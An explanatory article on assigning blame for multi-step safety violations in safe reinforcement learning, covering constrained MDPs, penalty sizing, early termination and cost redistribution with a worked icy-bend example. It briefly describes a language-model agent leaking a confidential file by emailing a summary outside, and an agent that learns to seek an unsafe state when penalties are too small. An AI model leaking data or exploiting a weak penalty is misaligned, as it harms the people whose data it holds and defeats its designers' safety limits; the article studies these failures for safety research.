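# Assigning blame to individual actions for safety violations that unfold over many steps

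## Why is blame hard to assign when a violation takes many steps?

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error while limiting the harm they do. An agent here is any program that makes a series of decisions, such as steering a car, recommending treatments for a patient or working through a software task. Many of the rules an agent must follow apply to the whole series. For example, a battery must last the journey, and a summary of a confidential file must not go to an outside address. An agent can break such rules even when no single action does. Training it then requires deciding how much of the harm to attribute to each step.

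In 1961 Marvin Minsky described the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions behind it, which researchers still call the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the task of estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. In most real problems, feedback is late and noisy and gives little sign of what caused it. Blame for a safety violation is hard to assign for the same reasons, and also because the numbers that express blame often count toward a limit on total harm, so a change to one can disturb the other.

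### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a car, its position, its speed and the road surface) and picks an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. Its states and actions, in order, form a *trajectory*, and the beginning of a trajectory up to some step is a *prefix*.

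The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps later counts as about 0.66.

Training uses estimates to search for the policy with the highest expected return. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. The *action value* is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state. The *advantage* is the action value minus the value, and it measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so errors in the estimated advantages cause errors in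 what the agent learns.

Pignatelli and colleagues use a small decision problem to show that an action can be optimal without influencing the outcome. The first action alone determines whether the agent gets the reward. If that action is the right one, every later action is optimal because no alternative would do better, but none of them contributes to the reward.

### The icy bend

This section illustrates the difficulty with an example that also applies to all the methods that follow. The numbers are invented. A car drives six steps towards an icy bend.

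| Step | What the car does | Chance of an eventual collision | Clearance margin (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaches the bend | 0.1 | 8 |
| 2 | Picks high speed | 0.5 | 7 |
| 3 | Does something irrelevant | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | Brakes late | 0.9 | 3 |
| 5 | Holds its lane | 0.9 | 1 |
| 6 | Hits a barrier | 1 | −1 |

The chance in each row is the probability that the drive will end in a collision if the car keeps following its policy after that step. The clearance margin is the distance between the car and the barrier, and it becomes negative once the car crosses the barrier's line. Nothing forbidden happens before step 6. The high speed would have done no harm if the car had braked earlier, and braking late might have been safe at low speed.

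### Costs, budgets and the price of a violation

Researchers usually keep harm apart from reward. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, each step yields a reward and also a *safety cost*, a number that is zero or more and records unsafe behaviour. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the standard form. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total safety cost. The task is then to

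maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the *budget*. The safety cost that a method places on one step is that step's *charge*. If a collision carries a charge of 1 and everything else a charge of 0, the expected total is simply the probability of a collision, and a budget of 0.05 allows one drive in twenty to end at the barrier.

Many training methods turn the budget into a penalty by means of a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost:

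L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The policy is trained to maximize L. The algorithm raises λ when the expected cost is over budget and lowers it, never below zero, when the cost is under. Suppose λ is 20 and the car collides in 10% of its drives. The penalty is 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1 unit of reward, and the algorithm raises λ. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out, a high λ at the end of training means the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

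The budget limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming describe a hypothetical policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They also tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the clearest example of the problem is an algorithm called CPO on one task. Its mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but the mean for its worst tenth of episodes was 139.

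If later costs aren't discounted, the constraint in a CMDP also doesn't depend on when in an episode a cost occurs. A cost of 1 at step 2 uses as much of the budget as a cost of 1 at step 6. The constraint therefore doesn't determine which step should receive the cost of a violation that took six steps to happen, although the agent may learn very different things from a cost at step 2 than from one at step 6.

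### Three kinds of temporally extended violation

A *temporally extended violation* is a breach that depends on several steps together. The difficulty of assigning blame varies with the kind of rule.

Some rules limit a running total. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Suppose the battery holds 25 units and each step uses 3. The total passes the limit at the ninth step, when it reaches 27, but that step uses no more than the others. Removing any one of the nine would bring the total down to 24, which is within the limit, so every step was necessary for the breach and the total gives no reason to blame one more than another.

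Other rules fix an order or a deadline. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a language-model agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outside address. Each action would pass inspection on its own, but the sequence leaks data. If the agent had sent its email before opening the file, nothing would have leaked. A missed deadline is stranger, because the violation is something the agent failed to do. When time runs out, there may be no action to blame, only earlier steps that the agent spent on something else.

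The remaining kind is an early mistake that makes later harm unavoidable. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a *dead end* as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does afterwards. They searched for such states in the intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Nobody could rerun the treatments, so these figures come from value functions fitted to old records and are better evidence of risk than of cause. Even so, they show that a harmful act may come many hours before the recorded harm. The icy bend is a milder case, because high speed at step 2 makes the collision much more likely but not certain.

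### What the current state leaves out

Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a policy can depend on the current state alone. This assumption often fails for rules that apply over many steps. Suppose a rule limits how much energy an electric car may use, and two cars are at the same place, one having used 3 units and the other 24. If the state records only position, a policy must treat the cars alike, even though one more step would break the rule only for the second.

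The agent therefore needs some form of memory, which is simple to add when the limit is on a running total. Jiang and colleagues add the cost so far to the state, so that the agent acts on a pair (s, c), where c grows at each step by that step's cost. They observe that a policy that ignores its history cannot in general be optimal when every trajectory has to stay within the limit, whereas the usual CMDP constrains only the average across trajectories. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks the remaining budget instead, which carries the same information.

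A single number is not always enough to summarize the past. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, tested rules over a moving window. One required a simulated walker to keep its average velocity over the last 50 steps below a threshold, and another barred an agent from spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. To predict whether the next step will break such a rule, the agent needs a record of what is about to drop out of the window. Their agent learned its own summary of the past, and a version without that summary complied less well, though still decently. For a rule about the order of events, a small automaton can record which events have already happened.

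Blame is also hard to assign when the state leaves out what the agent did earlier. Suppose the agent is about to send an email, and it has read the confidential file in half of its past episodes. If the state doesn't record whether it read the file, any estimate of the future cost of sending must average over both histories. The estimate is always 0.5, when it should be 1 if the agent has read the file and 0 if it hasn't, so harmless emails receive half of the blame that belongs to the leaks.

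When an early mistake happens, the state may already contain all the relevant information. At step 2, for example, the car's speed and the ice are both visible, but the penalty has not yet arrived.

### When the rule broke, and what brought it about

Computer scientists who check programs as they run can identify exactly when a rule is broken. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a rule as a safety property if every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi with defining such a prefix, called a *bad prefix*. The rule breaks at the end of the shortest bad prefix, which is step 6 in the icy bend example.

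That definition covers every continuation that can be written down, even physically impossible ones. A car sliding towards the barrier with no grip left has therefore not yet broken the rule, although it is already in a dead end. The breach may come well after the last chance to prevent it, and neither moment identifies the action responsible.

To find that action one has to ask how the prospects changed at each step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(hₜ) as the probability that an agent will succeed if it carries on from the prefix hₜ. The loss at step t is

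Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

When a run fails, the losses in the chance of success at each step add up to the starting chance, because the values in between cancel out. Dividing each loss by the starting chance gives shares of responsibility that sum to one. On the icy bend, the chance of avoiding the barrier is 0.9 after step 1. It falls by 0.4 at step 2, 0.4 at step 4 and 0.1 at step 6, and doesn't change at steps 3 and 5. Measured from the end of step 1, the shares are therefore four ninths, four ninths and one ninth. The last ninth may not reflect a choice at all, because luck also affects the chance of avoiding the barrier on ice.

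Shen and colleagues measured a coding agent's chance of success at many points in 47 failed runs by restarting it from those points, about 331 times per run. They then tested 95 distinct steps that four language-model judges had marked as the first mistake, and at 64 of them they found no drop in the agent's chance of success. Some of these comparisons used as few as 16 restarts on each side, so they could have missed small drops. But only 7 of the judges' 162 labels matched the step with the largest drop, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large mismatch.

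Other studies of language-model agents find the same distance between cause and symptom. They mostly concern failed tasks rather than broken safety rules, but the pattern applies to both. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses human annotations of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on models from 2025. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12 and showed a visible sign of trouble only around step 16. In the longer runs collected for *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a median of 48 steps followed the root cause. *PASTABench* (2026), which studies safety directly, marks the turn with the first warning sign and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm in each of 1,139 trajectories.

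A failed run doesn't always have exactly one step to blame. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and could verify a decisive step in just 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while the goal was still within reach, so no action had made success impossible. Other failures have several candidate steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it would have saved the run, and labels the earliest such step. If slower driving at step 2 or earlier braking at step 4 would each have saved the car, this rule assigns all the blame to step 2 and none to the late braking.

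### Changing the charge, or estimating an effect

Suppose everyone agrees that steps 2 and 4 deserve most of the blame. There are still two ways to get that judgement into training.

One approach is to change the charge for each step. The original charges on the icy bend are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. A designer could replace them with 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which follow the rise in the chance of a collision and still add up to 1 on this drive. The agent is then charged for high speed when it chooses it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) builds per-step charges where none existed. It starts from labels for whole trajectories, which indicate whether a violation occurred but not when, and learns a per-step signal that serves as the cost in training. The paper presents this signal as a useful surrogate and does not claim to recover the true cost of each step.

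The other way leaves the charge at step 6 and estimates how each action affects it, usually with a *cost critic*, a learned estimate of the safety cost still to come. Without discounting, an accurate critic would put that cost at 0.1 after step 1 and 0.5 after step 2. The increase of 0.4 counts against high speed, so training makes high speed less likely even though the charge at step 2 is still zero. Moving the charge would be unnecessary if the critic were always accurate, but it has to learn from collisions that are rare and arrive late, and it may need a great many drives to trace them back to step 2.

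The two routes also fail differently. More experience can correct a poor estimate, which doesn't change the definition of safe behaviour. But a misplaced penalty can become part of the objective, in which case even an agent that learns perfectly will learn the wrong behaviour.

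## What happens if only the final step is charged?

The simplest way to charge for a violation is *terminal attribution*, which places the whole charge on the step that completes it. In the icy bend example, step 6 gets a charge of 1 and the other steps get 0. There is a strong case for charging step 6, even though hitting the barrier was not the car's worst decision.

Penalizing only the final step, the collision, targets exactly what the designer wants to forbid. The designer doesn't have to decide whether speed or late braking caused the crash, so a mistaken theory of causes can't enter the objective. The agent can also find ways to be safe that the designer never considered. For example, a penalty on high speed would discourage fast driving even when the car brakes early, whereas a penalty on collisions leaves that option open.

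Charging only the final step also makes the cost critic's output easy to interpret. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a backup policy that takes over when the risk gets too high. Every episode ends at its first violation, so an undiscounted critic estimates the probability of a future violation.

### How learning carries the charge back

The agent still has to discover that its choice at step 2 mattered. One crude signal is the raw cost-to-go, the discounted sum of the charges from a given step onwards in the actual drive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charge at step 6 counts as 0.9⁴ = 0.656 at step 2. A better signal is how much the prediction of a perfect, undiscounted cost critic changes from one step to the next.

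| Step | What the car does | Raw cost-to-go | Change in the perfect critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Picks high speed | 0.656 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Does something irrelevant | 0.729 | 0 |
| 4 | Brakes late | 0.810 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Holds its lane | 0.900 | 0 |
| 6 | Hits a barrier | 1 | 0.1 |

The raw cost rises towards the crash whatever the car does, so the irrelevant act at step 3 gets a higher cost than the speeding at step 2. More data can remove this noise, because over many drives the difference in average cost between the irrelevant act and an equally harmless one shrinks to zero. Terminal attribution can therefore train the agent correctly. Its weakness is that the agent has to estimate each step's effect from experience.

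Real critics start out ignorant. A common method moves the estimate for each step towards that step's charge plus the current estimate for the next step:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α[cₜ + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q is the estimated cost still to come, cₜ is the charge and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the car makes one update per step as it drives. The first collision changes only the estimate for step 6. The second changes the estimate for step 5 as well, and the estimate for high speed at step 2 doesn't change until the fifth. Algorithms that replay old drives or look several steps ahead need fewer collisions, but looking further ahead brings back some of the noise.

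Rare violations make the problem worse. Suppose that telling two collision risks apart requires the gap between them to be at least twice the standard error of the estimated gap. The agent then needs about nine drives of each kind to distinguish a risk of 0.1 from a risk of 0.5, and about 1,500 of each if both risks are a hundred times smaller. As the agent becomes safer, it therefore gets less evidence about which of its actions are dangerous.

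Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make up for this shortage with simulated accidents. Their algorithm fits a model of the environment to real experience, runs the policy inside that model for ten steps at a time, and takes 90% of its training samples from these imagined runs. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, hitting its head on the ground. The algorithm earned at least as much reward as several methods that had no model, with a fraction of the violations. Without a penalty for violations, the same algorithm learned about as fast but had more violations, so the model alone doesn't explain the result. The approach depends on harm following soon after the mistake, because ten imagined steps can't include a crash that comes at step 50.

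### How large must the penalty be?

Even a perfect estimate of the cost won't help if the cost is too small to outweigh the reward. Suppose a designer drops the separate budget and subtracts a fixed penalty P from the reward at each collision. Speeding at step 2 gains 1 unit of reward at once and raises the risk of a collision by 0.4, and the penalty arrives four steps later. Speeding stops being worthwhile when

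0.4 × 0.9⁴ × P > 1, or P > 1 / (0.4 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 3.8.

If the crash came 20 steps later instead of four, P would have to exceed about 21.

If the penalty is too small, the car learns to speed despite the collisions. An agent can even learn to seek out the violation. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny problem in which each step carries a penalty of 1, a goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Reaching either one ends the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the episode sooner. Going to the goal is better only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

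Too large a penalty mainly slows learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones made learning slower. Thomas and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their robots. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study deterministic systems in which failure follows within a fixed time once it has become unavoidable. They prove that some finite penalty is always enough to make the optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can, and that any larger penalty does the same. But they warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration. An agent that receives a huge penalty early may keep away from everything nearby, including the safe route to its goal.

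The necessary penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands on a shelf and breaks if it hits the ground. Under their deliberately bad reward, the robot loses 1 unit per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, and gains 1 unit per unit of time while it falls. With the settings they plot, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one. A designer who did this would penalize the robot for leaving the shelf instead of for hitting the ground, and so would no longer be penalizing only the final step.

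The penalty needed depends just as much on the rest of the reward. The same paper simulates a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. If the satellite earns 1 unit at its target and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 unit whenever it is near the right distance, regardless of speed, the penalty must be 111. If the reward instead discourages high speed and thruster use, the penalty must be 136.

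Two of these papers offer a formula for the penalty. Thomas and colleagues assume a deterministic world in which an agent that breaks the rule stays stuck and pays C at every step from then on. Let H be the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation. A doomed agent earns at most the maximum reward for H steps and then pays C forever, while a safe agent earns at least the minimum reward forever. The safe agent comes out ahead if

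C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 4, C must exceed 0.52 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 5.2.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance. Their penalty is (R_max − R_min) × D / K, where D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode and K measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. A more random world makes K smaller, so the penalty has to be larger. An agent can rarely compute D or K, so their algorithm instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. In a navigation task where any collision ended the episode, it collided far less often than three standard algorithms, two of which had an explicit cost limit of zero, but it also earned less. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which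 can't be true in general. An agent that earns reward only at its goal already has a reason to avoid states that end the episode before it gets there, as the satellite example confirms.

A fixed penalty can prevent collisions, but it can't hold them to a chosen nonzero rate. The car always speeds if P is just below 3.8 and never speeds if P is just above it. At exactly 3.8, speeding, driving slowly, and any mixture of the two are equally good. A limit of one collision in twenty drives might require a particular mixture, but no fixed penalty makes that mixture the only best choice. Massiani and colleagues prove this with a similar two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

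### When does the harm become unavoidable?

If the agent knows how its world works, it can find the dangerous steps without having a single accident. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call a state *potentially unsafe* if no action in it can rule out an eventual violation. They find these states by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let U be the set of states that break the rule, and let H now stand for the last step. Then U_H = U, and for each earlier step h,

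U_h = U_h₊₁ ∪ {states in which every action might lead into U_h₊₁}.

The safe actions at step h are those that can't lead into U_h₊₁.

Suppose an escape lane opens on the icy bend at step 4. Turning into it would certainly save the car, but if the car misses the lane, nothing it does afterwards can rule out a collision. The recursion works backwards from the barrier, adding the car's situation after step 5 and then after step 4. It stops there because the car still had a safe action at step 4, the last point at which it could be sure of avoiding the harm. The recursion assigns no blame to the high speed at step 2, even though that speed raised the chance of a collision by 0.4, because the car could still have saved itself at step 4.

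A state counts as potentially unsafe if every action leaves some chance of a bad outcome, however small, whereas a dead end in the sepsis research makes a bad outcome certain. If the car had a one-in-a-million chance of skidding on the ice into the barrier whatever it did, the recursion would mark every state as potentially unsafe, including the start, and give the car no guidance. Xiong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one policy is completely safe.

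They also cover the case where the agent doesn't know the dynamics. Their algorithm begins by treating every action as safe, records each new state an action leads to, and repeats the recursion before every episode. It can therefore avoid a dangerous transition only after experiencing it. They prove that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. They also prove that no algorithm that learns the task well can improve on that rate. In their simulations, the algorithm reached the best reward possible without violations, while algorithms designed for an average budget settled on policies that kept violations low only on average.

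### Ending the episode at the violation

Designers often end the episode when a violation happens, so that the agent also loses all the reward it could have earned later. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of this practice in which the agent receives a single termination reward and nothing more. It proves that, for deterministic problems, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem if the termination reward is low enough. This condition matters because, when every step carries a penalty, ending the episode early lets the agent avoid the remaining penalties.

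Early termination also spares the agent from exploring what happens after a violation. If half of all states are forbidden, the theory of Sun and colleagues implies that the worst-case loss of reward during learning is about half as large. But random exploration soon ends in a violation, so the agent rarely gets far from its starting point. Sun and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network, which summarizes the last few steps and helps the agent handle states it has seldom visited.

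Their main test was a maze 16 units wide, in which the agent had 32 steps to reach a goal without touching lava. Their agent succeeded in ten out of ten trials on an easy version and eight out of ten on a hard one. Three other algorithms managed two to four successes on the easy maze and none to two on the hard one. This result doesn't separate the effect of termination from that of the network, but another experiment does. When simulated walking robots had to move without falling, agents learned to walk only if falling ended the episode, whether or not they had the network.

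Strict termination can prevent learning on a more complex robot. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torques and contact forces. An untrained robot always breaks at least one limit, so it may never receive useful feedback. Two strict versions of their method earned a reward of 0, including one that imitated early termination as Sun and colleagues define it. However, the imitation used *CaT*'s training set-up, so it is weak evidence about the recurrent network.

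They made termination a matter of degree. A violation removes a fraction of all future reward, and the fraction grows with the size of the violation, up to a cap. Suppose the cap is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half as much as the worst recent excess. The robot then loses 12.5% of its future reward and can still learn how to get back within the limit. This version earned a reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limits 0.5% of the time, while an existing constrained method earned 593.2 and exceeded them 8% of the time. Because a torque limit applies to a single moment, the experiment is evidence about how harsh termination should be, but only indirect evidence about how to assign blame across many steps.

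### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Jiang and colleagues, who put the running total of cost into the state, also penalize the agent for exceeding the limit. If the total before step t is c and the step adds a cost of d, the step that crosses the limit pays

λ(c + d) / γᵗ,

and each later step pays λd / γᵗ. In the battery example, the ninth step pays for all 27 units. Dividing by γᵗ cancels the discount, so a breach at step 90 weighs as much as one at step 9. This removes the problem of penalties that shrink with delay.

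Their argument about the size of λ is short. Let A be the best return the agent could earn by ignoring the limit, and B the best it could earn without ever exceeding it. The policy that is best under the penalty must do at least as well as the policy that earns B, so its expected penalty can't be more than A − B. It follows that the chance of a breach is at most α if

λ ≥ (A − B) / (α × limit).

With returns of 100 and 90, a limit of 25 and an acceptable chance of 5%, the bound guarantees compliance at λ = 8, but the resulting policy may be more cautious than the rule requires.

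Jiang and colleagues tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid with pits. Crossing a pit added between 1 and 1.5 to the total cost, and the limit was 2, so the agent could cross only one without exceeding it. Both their algorithms kept the average cost within the limit after 1,000 episodes. One of the two competing safe methods earned more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost, and the other also exceeded the limit. Values of λ from 1 to 10 worked well, while 0.001 had almost no effect. The method is precise mainly about when the total crosses the limit, though Jiang and colleagues describe it as precise credit assignment. In the battery example, the first eight steps still receive no charge, so a critic has to pass the blame back to them.

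*Saute RL* (2022) also tracks the accumulated cost, and presents this as a change to the environment rather than a new learning algorithm. It aims to satisfy the limit with probability one. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses a running total, but argues that such an absolute requirement can cause problems for dynamic programming, which computes values by working backwards, and probably for deep reinforcement learning too.

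Ending an episode at the first violation sometimes works better than keeping a running total. Sun and colleagues trained a simulated car on a task with a budget of 50 units of cost per episode, where entering a hazard added 1 to the cost. One version of the agent could see its remaining budget and time. Another had no budget, and its episode ended at the first cost. The stricter version had a lower cost and earned more reward. But that car could do its task without entering any hazards. The same rule would not work for limiting an electric car's battery use, because every step uses some battery and a budget of zero would prevent the car from moving.

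## Can cost be moved to earlier steps without changing what counts as safe?

When only the last step carries a cost, the agent has to work out which earlier steps were to blame. *Return decomposition* does this in advance by training a model to predict an episode's final cost, then assigning each step a cost equal to how much it changed the prediction. These costs still add up to the original, so a limit on total cost allows the same policies as before, provided late costs count as much as early ones. But most training methods discount late costs, so moving a cost to an earlier step can change which policies stay within the limit.

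### Return decomposition in RUDDER

The idea comes from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for speeding up learning when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. The paper gives the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The repairer knows the sale price, but the delivery costs come only after the repair. If the repair bill already included the average delivery cost, the repairer could decide by averaging past bills.

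RUDDER tries to move reward to earlier steps until the expected reward still to come is zero after every step. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward. When the original reward comes only at the end, this happens exactly when the expected new reward at each step equals the change in the action value:

E[Rₜ] = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

q is the action value in the original problem. It is unknown when training starts, so RUDDER estimates its changes. An LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier in a sequence, predicts the final return after every step. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction, and an extra reward at the end makes up for any remaining error.

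A perfect critic's predictions would change by the same amounts, but RUDDER puts the changes into the reward. It also learns them differently, because its LSTM learns from the outcomes of complete episodes rather than from its own estimate for the next step. The LSTM's consecutive predictions also rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel in the difference between them.

In one test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right pair far faster than the alternatives, which included several forms of potential-based shaping. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 and finished with a higher score on 29, close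 to the 26 expected by chance. The gains were clearer on four games chosen for their delayed rewards.

### Moving a safety cost

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety costs. Its method, RCI, is for *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything new. A person or a program watches each episode and stops it at the first unsafe step. The episode's total cost C is 1 if it was stopped and 0 otherwise. Unlike TraCeS, RCI can't get more labels during training.

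Let pₜ be the model's prediction of C after step t, with p₀ = 0. The charge for step t is

cₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁,

and the last step, T, also pays the correction C − p_T. The table applies this rule to the crash on the icy bend and to an invented second drive, in which the car picks the same high speed but brakes early. The model is accurate for a car that usually brakes late.

| Step | Crash: prediction | Crash: charge | Early braking: prediction | Early braking: charge |
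|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

Choosing high speed now adds a cost of 0.4 immediately, and braking early subtracts 0.45, which is most of the 0.5 accumulated up to that point. CMDPs are usually defined without negative costs, but they are essential here because the second car would otherwise accumulate a cost of 0.5 for a drive in which nothing went wrong.

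The proof that the budget keeps its meaning is short. Adding up the charges for one trajectory gives

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_(T−1)) + (C − p_T) = C,

because every prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except p₀, which is zero. The equation holds for every trajectory, so it also holds for the average over the trajectories of any policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected cost before and after the move, and the same policies stay within any given budget. The Lagrangian penalty doesn't change either, whatever the value of λ, so the best policy stays the same. None of this requires accurate predictions, because the correction at the end absorbs any error.

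### What happens when later costs count for less

The proof uses an undiscounted sum, but Gelo and colleagues define the cost limit on a discounted total, with a discount factor below 1. Their training rule also discounts future charges. This mismatch is common. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, trained their value functions on discounted targets but evaluated the policies on undiscounted totals. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that a cost limit must be on the same scale as the cost it limits.

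With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 weighs 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 at step 100 and 0.904 at step 10. Moving it from step 100 to step 10 therefore makes it about 2.5 times as heavy. The effect on a whole trajectory follows from multiplying each charge by γᵗ and collecting the terms that contain each prediction:

γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᵀc_T = γᵀC + (1 − γ)(γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹p_(T−1))

In this formula, c_T includes the final correction. The term γᵀC is the discounted cost before any of it is moved to earlier steps. The rest is extra cost added at every step where the model predicts some chance of a violation, and it disappears only if γ is 1 or the predictions average to zero.

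With γ = 0.9, the surcharge raises the discounted cost of the crash from 0.53 to 0.73, and that of the drive with early braking from 0 to 0.09. A policy that always follows the early-braking drive never hits the barrier, so it meets any budget under the original charges, but it exceeds a budget of 0.05 under the moved charges. The theorem therefore fails in a discounted CMDP.

The added cost isn't always harmful. If all the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a crash rises toward its undiscounted value of 1 without exceeding it. But safe drives with near misses also incur a cost. A designer might want to discourage near misses, but the size of this penalty depends on the model's predictions and how long the danger lasts, which the designer didn't choose.

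Even after the budget is converted to a discounted scale, the number of crashes it permits depends on when their cost is counted. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts the budget by multiplying the permitted rate of dangerous steps by (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ), where N is the length of the episode. This assumes that dangerous steps are spread evenly over the episode. Suppose a designer allows five crashes per hundred drives of 100 steps each, which is a rate of 0.0005 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is about 0.032. If every crash happens at step 100, that limit permits crashes in almost 9% of drives. Moving the whole cost of each crash to step 10 lowers that figure to about 3.5% under the same limit.

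One repair is to preserve the discounted total instead of the plain one. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), a paper on using language-model servers to stabilize a power grid, divides a trajectory into segments and proves that every policy keeps its value if the discounted rewards in each segment add up to the same amount as before. For a single segment, it is enough to multiply each moved charge by γᵀ⁻ᵗ. This requires knowing when the episode ended, which recorded data shows. But the repair restores the theorem by bringing back the original discount on delayed harm. The charge for high speed on the icy bend falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.9⁴ = 0.26, and it would fall further if the crash came later.

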